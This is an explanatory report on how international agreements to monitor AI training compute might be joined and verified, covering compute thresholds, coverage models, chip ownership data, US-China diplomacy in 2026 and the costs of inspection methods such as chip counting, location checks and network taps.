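# Membership and verification in international agreements to monitor AI training compute

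## What a compute-monitoring agreement is and who could join it

In a compute-monitoring agreement, states or companies declare the computing power they use to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and let others check their declarations. The idea is modeled on arms control. Inspectors would count computer chips and determine what the chips are doing, just as arms inspectors count missiles and account for uranium. No such international agreement exists as of December 2026, so researchers who study how one might work rely on formal models, data about who owns the chips, the record of older inspection regimes, and AI companies' voluntary pledges.

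An agreement among countries with few relevant chips would reassure nobody, no matter how strict its inspections were, but each additional participant adds sites to inspect and secrets to protect. The states and companies that have accepted the rules and the checks are *members*, and together they form the *coalition*.

### Training compute and thresholds

Developers *train* a modern AI model by running a very large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers slightly at each step. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both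 near the frontier that year. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round number chosen for illustration, would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

Developers also improve their models with better algorithms and data, but a verifier is unlikely to be able to count these, because anyone can copy them and send them abroad within hours. Chips are easier to follow because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. Their supply chain is also concentrated, so a verifier can track new chips from the factory onwards. Large installations use a lot of electricity, which is hard to conceal.

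A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which an agreement's rules apply. With a threshold in place, the great majority of AI users have no contact with inspectors. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unregulated. They set these thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting them too high could do enormous harm.

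A low threshold is harder to verify, however. The illustrative chip above would reach 10²² FLOP on its own in under four months, and a hundred such chips would do it in little more than a day, so the argument that dangerous training needs a conspicuous industrial site is much weaker at this scale than at the frontier. A threshold that seemed cautious when the parties signed may also be lax some years later, because better algorithms and data let developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties revise the thresholds, and would also restrict some research into algorithms.

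### From declaration to response

A hypothetical state that had just joined such an agreement would begin by declaring, say, 100,000 AI chips at five data centres. Inspectors would visit the sites to count the chips, and would also compare the declaration with evidence that the state does not control, such as manufacturers' sales records. Scher and colleagues list other methods for locating chips, including intelligence gathering, power-consumption monitoring, whistleblower reports and *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a site because another party suspects it.

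Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. The same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, which engineers call *inference*. Checking the workload therefore starts with telling these two uses apart. Members have the most reason to worry about their secrets during this check, because an inspector who learns enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn other things.

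Now suppose the sales records show 104,000 chips delivered. The missing 4,000 may have burnt out, a clerk may have made a mistake, or the state may have *hidden capacity*, meaning relevant chips that nobody has declared to the verifier. At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than nine months. The *response window*, the time members have to respond to a violation once they discover it, therefore depends on the threshold they set as well as on how fast their inspectors work. Nine months would give members time to ask for an explanation, then send a challenge inspection, then threaten sanctions, but they would probably learn of a three-day run only after it had finished. The responses Scher and colleagues envisage range from sanctions and visa bans to, if needed, disrupting the offending project.

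So far the example leaves open whether the agreement limits anything. Under *monitoring alone*, the state may train a model of any size as long as it declares the run truthfully, and only a false or missing declaration breaks the rules. Under monitoring that enforces a limit, even an honest declaration of an oversized run is proof of a violation. Inspectors might do much the same work in both cases, but members give up more under a limit. With monitoring alone, they spend money, accept delays and lose some secrecy, and risk falls only through what governments do with the information, for instance by calming fears of a rival's secret project. With a limit, members also forgo models they would otherwise have built, and they have a stronger motive to cheat because a successful cheat ends up with a model that its competitors may not have.

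### States and developers as members

Only states can admit inspectors to their territory, compel companies to report, and direct customs officers and intelligence services to look for undeclared chips. When a state joins, the agreement covers every developer under its jurisdiction.

A developer can give an outside auditor access to its own sites, training records and staff without waiting for a treaty. However, it cannot bind its rivals to do the same, and it cannot always open the buildings where its models are trained, since many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. The pledges AI companies have made so far amount, at most, to this limited kind of membership.

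Renting also complicates membership for states, because the chips may be in one country and the developer in another. In November 2026 the US government restricted access to advanced processors through overseas data centres. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that such access had let Chinese organisations rent capacity without buying restricted hardware. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count such chips by location or by user. Counting by location would make a country with large data centres an important member even if it had no notable developer of its own. If chips were counted by user, China's signature would cover some in other countries, where China cannot admit inspectors.

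### Two proposed coalitions

Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They fear that *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. The two countries would form the initial Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of parties needed to change the rules small. They want ordinary membership to grow to include as many countries as possible, with inducements for joining and pressure on those that stay out.

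They want nearly every country to join because wider membership would make a pause last longer. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. China's membership would therefore roughly quadruple the delay, though these are rough estimates from comparisons of 2025 models, and the authors add that nobody knows how far the most advanced models are from superintelligence. Whether the pause could last for the decades they think may be necessary would depend on the remaining states.

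In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation and explicitly not as a forecast. The MIRI team's proposal also centres on these two states, but it would cap the size of training runs and restrict research. Readers discussing Plan A under its announcement describe a world that keeps building data centres while governments hold back progress in algorithms. A verifier under Plan A would therefore have a growing number of chips to monitor.

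One of those readers objected that researchers might discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. Regulating giant data centres would then delay the danger but not avert it. Another reader thought this unlikely, saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but he did not explain how he got that figure. If the first reader is right, an agreement could cover less of the danger over time even as new members brought more of the world's chips under it.

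### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced so far concerns monitoring compute. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both official wordings, which differ mainly in the White House's use of President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

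Trump's own comments at the time were discouraging for any stronger agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, on sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up." These remarks rule out a limit on training and much of the openness that monitoring alone would require. He put the American lead at a year or more, at least twice the MIRI team's estimate, and a government that believes it is that far ahead will think it has more to lose by stopping.

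Preparations for the November exchange suggested that its topics would be modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, spoke of sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, listed grading risks, setting rules for reporting incidents and giving more countries a voice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had spoken at a technical level and had nothing to announce, as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

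Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details on what these would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent reported a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it remains unclear whether it took place that day or what it produced. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

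Britain envisions a different membership. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to conclude an international "pact" on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, one person familiar with the discussions compared the approach to a coalition of the willing, and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Few people know what form the pact would take. Since most frontier development happens in the United States and China, a compute pact without them would not cover most of the relevant chips.

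### Coverage, net benefit and where membership might stop

*Coverage* is the share of relevant frontier compute that members hold. *Effective coverage* includes only the part that the verifier can credibly check: if members hold 80% of the compute and the verifier can vouch for three quarters of that, effective coverage is 60% (invented figures, like those below). The *coverage value* is the reduction in risk, together with any other benefit, that a given coverage brings. Against it stand the *verification cost*, which includes money, staff, delay and the exposure of secrets, and the cost of following the rules. The difference is the agreement's *net benefit*:

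net benefit = coverage value − verification cost − cost of following the rules

Whether a coalition should admit its *marginal member*, the next candidate to join, depends on whose benefits one counts. Suppose that admitting a candidate would bring added safety worth 6 to the existing members, 2 to the candidate and 4 to everyone who stays outside. Verifying the newcomer would cost the members 7, and following the rules would cost the newcomer 3. The candidate would lose 1 by joining, so it does better by *free-riding*, which means staying out and enjoying the safety that members pay for. Members and candidate together would lose 2, but the world as a whole would gain 2 because outsiders would benefit without paying anything.

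The coalition's net benefit is highest when one more member would add as much to the members' costs as to the value they receive. Voluntary joining stops when the next candidate would do no better inside the agreement than outside it. For the world as a whole, membership should grow until another member would cost all parties together more than the total benefit to members and non-members.

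## How the value of coverage changes as members join

If every country except the United States and China signed a compute agreement, it would cover less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, whereas the United States could cover about 72% by signing alone. These figures follow from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Using customs records and domestic production data, Epoch estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

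### Who holds the compute

The American share of each year's new supply is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter relaying Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. If negotiators counted chips instead of computing power, they would give China nearly twice the weight.

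Epoch also estimates who owns the chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 processor. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of them, and the five largest American "hyperscalers", the companies that build data centres on the greatest scale, owned over 70% together, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, use the same data to divide up the remainder. If the owners joined roughly in order of size, coverage would grow as follows (end of 2025, rounded):

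| Owner joining | Million H100-equivalents | Cumulative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 42% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 54% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 66% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 71% |
| All Chinese companies | 1.1 | 76% |
| Other companies Epoch can name, such as xAI | 1.4 | 83% |
| Smaller and unknown owners | 3.4 | 100% |

Five companies would bring in 71% of the compute by joining. Covering the last 17% would take a great many signatures, some from owners nobody has identified. In an agreement between states, the United States alone would bring in whatever compute those five companies keep on its soil by signing.

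The table has gaps that matter to a verifier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, not the developer that trains on it. It doesn't record where the chip is, and it leaves smuggled chips out of the Chinese total. These omissions affect China most. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including these chips would raise the Chinese share from just over 5% to about 9%, with a range of 7% to 13%.

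*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also counts foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Two of its writers worked separately, one adding up supplies and the other estimating what China's models need, and both arrived at about 2.8 million. That would be 14% of Epoch's world total, but they trust the number only to within a factor of ten. China's share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in electrical power and gets a Chinese share of around 11%. Using older data on large computing clusters, Epoch AI found that China had 15% in May 2025, though the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese cluster figures are lower bounds. China is a distant second on all these measures, but a treaty that allotted votes or inspection costs by share would have to choose among them.

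Ranking developers by the compute they use gives another order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI first at the end of 2025 with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, then Google DeepMind (1.6 million), Anthropic (1.2 million), Meta's AI laboratory (1.0 million) and SpaceXAI (0.6 million). The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. Together the five used about 6 million, well under half of the world's working AI chips. Cloud customers and systems that recommend videos or advertisements used much of the rest.

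Whether those other chips belong in the denominator depends on the agreement. If it only requires monitoring, members might care mainly about the developers already at the frontier, in which case a handful of companies would provide most of the coverage. If it limits training, the verifier would also have to count chips used for other work, such as ranking videos, because they could be switched to a forbidden training run. Under either kind of agreement, the parties would have to repeat the count often. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power in place that December was less than a year old.

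### Three shapes of coverage value

The members' 82% share of compute doesn't measure how much safer anyone is. Economists have studied the same problem for *public goods*, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues count protection from AI's harms as a public good, along with a stable climate and the absence of a world war.

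Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the value of such a good depends on how individual contributions combine. He imagined an island where each resident builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the weakest contribution determines everyone's safety, whereas in the ordinary case contributions add up. Scott Barrett applied this distinction to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One of his examples was smallpox, which could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. In later work on climate treaties, he studied thresholds, where a small shortfall in collective effort can cause a catastrophe.

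Let R be the risk that complete coverage would remove, set at 100 for illustration, and let c be effective coverage as a fraction between 0 and 1. In the *proportional* case each covered share removes an equal part of the risk:

coverage value = R × c

Measuring value in proportion to the share of compute covered fits harms that arise from individual projects and stay limited, such as fraud committed with a badly guarded model. With perfect verification, the United States would add 72 to the value and China 10. Fifty countries with 0.1% of compute each would add 5 in total.

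In the *threshold* case little happens until coverage reaches a critical share, c*:

coverage value = 0 if c is below c*, and R if c is at or above c*

Racing is the natural example of a threshold. Two governments might both prefer to go slowly, but neither will while someone outside the agreement could overtake them. Suppose they feel secure once 80% of the world's compute is under inspection. The United States, with 72%, then achieves nothing by joining alone, and adding China's 10% produces the full value of 100. But if the verifier could vouch for only 95% of their combined compute, effective coverage would be 78% and the value would fall back to zero. In practice, the value would probably rise steeply around the threshold rather than all at once, and nobody knows where the threshold lies.

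The MIRI team estimates that China's membership would roughly quadruple the length of a pause, although China holds only around a tenth of the compute. This estimate fits better if a member's value depends on how advanced its developers are than if it is proportional to the member's compute. China's developers are the most advanced outside the agreement, and a country with the same number of chips but no strong developers would add far less.

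In the *weakest-link* case one uncovered project can undo the rest. Suppose that N projects in the world are capable of causing a catastrophe, that m of them remain outside the agreement, and that each outside project causes one with probability p, independently of the others. If projects inside are safe and R now stands for the loss from a catastrophe, then

coverage value = R × [(1 − p)^m − (1 − p)^N]

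The first term in the brackets is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with m projects outside the agreement, and the second is the chance with no agreement at all. If ten projects each had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), bringing in eight of them would raise the chance of avoiding one from 0.1% to 25%. The ninth would raise it to 50% and the tenth to 100%, so the last two members would together add three times as much as the first eight. If p were 1%, each new member would add about one percentage point regardless of when it joined, and the proportional formula would work nearly as well.

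So people may disagree about the value of a partial coalition because they disagree about p. The MIRI Technical Governance Team puts p very high for any project that builds superintelligence with present methods, and argues that one reckless project outside the coalition would make every member's sacrifices pointless. Someone who expects accidents to be rare or containable will see much more value in a coalition with 82% coverage.

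The weakest-link formula no longer includes the share c because it depends on the number of capable projects. An agreement could cover 99% of the world's compute and still leave a capable project outside. At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's compute was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the illustrative speed used earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that many chips would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six days.

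The MIRI team nevertheless argues that partial adoption is not fatal, because m can fall either when a project comes under the agreement or when it loses the means to do anything dangerous.

### Members that control the chip supply

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would add little coverage, but outsiders would have great trouble buying new AI chips without them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply much of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for printing circuits, and the machines that apply it.

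Which of these countries has the most leverage depends on which step is in shortest supply. In 2025 that was packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This favoured Taiwan and South Korea. Epoch forecasts that Huawei, the outsider best placed to build its own supply chain, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory.

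A supply-chain country that joins can raise coverage over time even if it adds no chips of its own. Under an agreement that only monitors compute, the United States and China would keep building. If their compute tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, and the supplying countries joined and all sales to non-members stopped, coverage would rise from 82% to 93% after one year and 98% after two. That would be a large gain in the proportional case. But non-members would still have the chips they started with, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents on the end-2025 figures. The weakest-link risk would decline only as those chips wore out or became too few for whatever dangerous training then required. If members had also agreed to stop building, coverage would hardly rise.

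These countries are therefore most valuable as members if they join early, before outsiders have stocked up. They also have to enforce the rules at home. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* describes how TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export restrictions. The dies provided computing power equal to about a million H100s, roughly what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Heim thought this far exceeded all smuggling, which he put at tens of thousands of chips. Epoch later estimated smuggling at 660,000 H100-equivalents, which makes the two amounts comparable.

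Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory will work, and judge that the parties could halt production if it failed. Their study covers only technical feasibility and leaves aside commercial objections, which would be strong in a country whose companies depend on exporting chips or chipmaking machines.

### Work that moves to non-members

An agreement can also push activity outside. If a new member holds a share s of the world's compute and a fraction λ of the work it would have done moves to countries without inspectors, then

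added effective coverage = s × (1 − λ)

A member with 10% that loses a fifth of its work in this way adds 8 percentage points of coverage instead of 10. In the weakest-link case the loss can be much worse, because the fifth that leaves may be enough for a new project that inspectors can't reach.

There is good evidence that training moves abroad when rules make it hard to do at home. American export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so they rented them in other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, China's rented compute in foreign data centres was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. This was about a fifth of China's total compute and about a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese,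 added 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put another 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool, but the American authorities returned the applications without acting on them.

ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative, and they have changed a good deal. In April it put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese compute. Still, the shift overseas is hard to dispute, and so is its concentration. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but it would be a valuable member of a compute agreement because inspectors there could see so much of the compute that had moved overseas.

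The American rule of November 2026 is meant to reverse this displacement. It requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. The rule doesn't yet apply to data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this company is probably ByteDance. How much the rule restricts these sites therefore depends largely on how officials interpret the exemption. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by just over a month by the end of 2028.

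None of this involved a monitoring agreement. The Chinese companies went abroad to get chips they could not buy. A member's developers would go abroad to escape inspectors or a limit. Monitoring alone would give them little reason to do so, unless they feared for their secrets, but a cap on training would give them much more. The MIRI team points out that a coalition that checked how members' chips are used would at least catch outsiders renting them. Developers trying to avoid the agreement would therefore have to use data centres that non-members own.

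The evidence that researchers would move is much weaker. The MIRI team argues that few people can advance frontier AI, and that even a handful settling in a non-member country would disproportionately strengthen its projects. The argument is plausible, but the team offers no measurements. Researchers certainly respond to money, and Meta recruited some in 2025 with enormous pay packages. But changing employers in California is a much smaller step than moving to a country under sanctions, where chips may also be scarce.

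Customers might also move to companies outside the agreement. The MIRI team expects that companies free of inspection costs could undercut those that pay them, and that the companies losing business would then lobby their governments against joining. Epoch's revenue figures provide little support for this so far. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although Epoch thinks demand may be surging for models that anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek's. But nobody currently pays for treaty inspections, so these figures can't show what customers would do if members' prices rose.

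### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Progress in algorithms and data can make a threshold lax, and it also puts a list of relevant actors out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

At the illustrative chip speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 39,000 chips for a month. If the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months, a developer could match it after four years with about 600 chips. At the slowest rate in the range, it would need about 3,600, and at the fastest, about 50. Many universities and mid-sized companies could afford 600 chips, but almost none could afford 39,000. The past trend may not continue for four years, and it may not hold for the capabilities that an agreement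 is meant to control, but even the slowest rate would cut the number of chips needed more than tenfold.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The report attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data. Having 90 times fewer parameters does not necessarily mean that the model took 90 times less compute to train, because developers can train a small network on a great deal of data. The benchmarks also cover only some of a model's abilities.

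The number of models above fixed compute thresholds is also forecast to grow, in this case because developers keep spending more. Kumar and Manning predicted in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. There will be fewer developers than models, since one company can release several. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, they expected a steady 14 to 16 a year.

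Which count of actors matters depends on what members fear. If they mainly fear falling behind a rival, the relevant actors are those near the front. Their number may stay small, because better algorithms also help the leaders and the largest runs keep growing. If members fear a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, every actor able to reach that capability counts, however far behind the leaders it is. Koopmanschap and Barten mean this second case when they warn that enforcement becomes harder as the compute needed for a violation falls.

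At the illustrative speed, 760 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI proposal, in about fifteen days. Under the new American rule, a foreign data centre may give a Chinese company access to roughly that many H100s without a licence.

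## What it costs to verify each member's declared compute

A country that joins with 760 chips adds far less coverage than one that joins with three million, but both must negotiate access for inspectors, set up an office to file declarations and decide how to protect their secrets. Every new member adds these costs. The cost of inspections grows with the number of sites and chips. The coalition also needs a secretariat, a registry of chips and a research programme, even if it has only two members.

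### The cost formula

Let F be the shared costs and g the cost that comes with one signature. Let a be the cost of checking a site and b the cost of checking a chip, while x and y are the numbers of sites and chips that inspectors check in a given member. The total verification cost T of a coalition with n members is then

T = F + (g₁ + a·x₁ + b·y₁) + … + (gₙ + a·xₙ + b·yₙ)

and a newcomer adds a marginal cost M:

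M = g + a·x + b·y

The newcomer always raises the total. It lowers the average cost per member, T/n, whenever M is smaller than that average.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the shared costs are $60 million a year, each signatory adds $3 million, and each site costs $1 million to verify, including checks of its chips. Two founders with 40 sites each would pay $146 million in total, or $73 million each. A third member with 10 sites would add $13 million, raising the total to $159 million but lowering the average to $53 million. If the third member had 90 sites instead, it would add $93 million and the average would rise to about $80 million.

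A lower average cost per member is a poor reason to admit a country, though. If the two founders are the United States and China, which hold 82% of the world's compute, they pay about $1.8 million for each percentage point of coverage. Adding a country with one site and 0.1% of the compute would cost only $4 million and lower the average to $50 million per member. But that is $40 million per percentage point of coverage. Members who fear a single uncovered project might still think that worth paying, but those who value coverage in proportion to compute would not.

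Secrets may not add up so neatly. If every member worries about what every other member's inspectors might learn, the losses grow with the number of pairs. With a loss of e each time one member's secrets are exposed to another, the total is

cost of exposed secrets = e × n × (n − 1)

Suppose inspections expose each member's confidential information to every other member, at a hypothetical cost of $0.5 million per exposure per year. Two members would then lose a total of $1 million a year, and twenty would lose $190 million. A shared inspectorate could limit these losses if it told members only whether each declaration was true and its staff did not pass what they learned to their own governments.

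### Counting chips at declared sites

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that they also install security cameras to check that the chips are not moved. Most of the cost is travel and staff time, so it grows mainly with the number of sites.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export rules. They consider on-site inspection well established and highly effective, but too labour-intensive for routine use. The US export-control agency has little money for inspections, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the agency's work in 2027 would be enough.

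A visit can also fail to detect missing chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. The indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the machines work and look for tampering with the labels, which makes each chip slower to check.

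Cameras cost less than visits, but an operator might replace the live feed with a synthetic one. A verifier could instead name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it in. This should disrupt the owner very little, as one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 such chips already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. The United States could receive the chips at its embassies, but rival members would have to agree on a place they both trusted.

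The cheapest check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server, and a cryptographic key in the chip identifies it. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nearly all of this cost is shared and hardly changes when another member joins.

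Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for later chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. However, the method cannot locate chips in transit or storage, and an operator with very fast private connections might make a chip appear to be somewhere else. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

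### Measuring power and network traffic

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would combine inspectors stationed at data centres with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods could not show that chips were not doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The cost of a weak verification method would then include the value of the idle hardware.

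Power readings show roughly how heavily the chips have been used. Inspectors can add up the operator's declared work and check whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the sensors, their tamper-proof housings and the models that predict a workload's power use among the research problems that remain open. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could distinguish training from other work if a state were determined to deceive.

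They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Members could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, at a cost that grows with the number of chips.

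A network tap gives more detailed evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a *hash* of the passing data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data. The verifier keeps the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator, who has kept the data, then has to produce the data matching those hashes and show that the declared work generates them.

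Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives needed to store a year of traffic from a site with 100,000 chips would cost at most €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. They assumed extremely wasteful storage, so the real figure could be far lower. Their estimate does not cover the physical surveillance needed to rule out a hidden cable or radio link, or the machines needed to repeat the declared work.

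Nobody has built the complete device, and it would not catch everything. In the worst case estimated, a site with 200,000 chips could still hide about 40 megabits of data per second in its ordinary answers to customers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

### Re-running declared work

A verifier can check an operator's account of a training run by repeating part of it on other machines and comparing the results. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier would repeat randomly chosen segments. For example, repeating one thousandth of the work of a 100,000-chip site would take about 100 comparable chips running continuously. The cost therefore depends on how much work is declared and what share of it members choose to repeat.

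Rounding makes verification harder because two honest runs of the same program may give slightly different results. The verifier has to allow for these differences, and a member can cheat within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released software in 2026 that removes the differences, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Finding a place to do the re-running is probably the larger obstacle. The machines would handle the operator's models and data, so both sides would need to be sure that nothing could leak. Scher and Thiergart call such a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and I know of no published price for one.

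### Mechanisms built into the chips

A chip could also record its own activity and sign the record with its key. Baker and colleagues think this could give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but it has unsolved technical problems, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree completely about the cost of hardware mechanisms that rival states could rely on. Optimists expect that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

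In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test a secure processor that attaches to existing chips. Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 list of checks usable within about a year includes on-chip location checks but no on-chip record of training.

Once a verification mechanism is ready, how fast it spreads depends on whether members are still buying chips. If every new chip had the mechanism and compute kept growing at its 2025 rate, two thirds of all compute would have it after one year and eight ninths after two. If members had agreed to stop adding chips, they would have to modify the ones they already owned.

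### How many chips to check

Before most of these designs existed, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculated how few chips an inspector might need to examine. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) In Shavit's proposal, at random moments each chip saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory, and the operator keeps a record of every training run. An inspector reads a chip's hashes and checks which declared run produced them. One hash from a forbidden run proves a violation, so the inspector needs to find only one of the chips involved.

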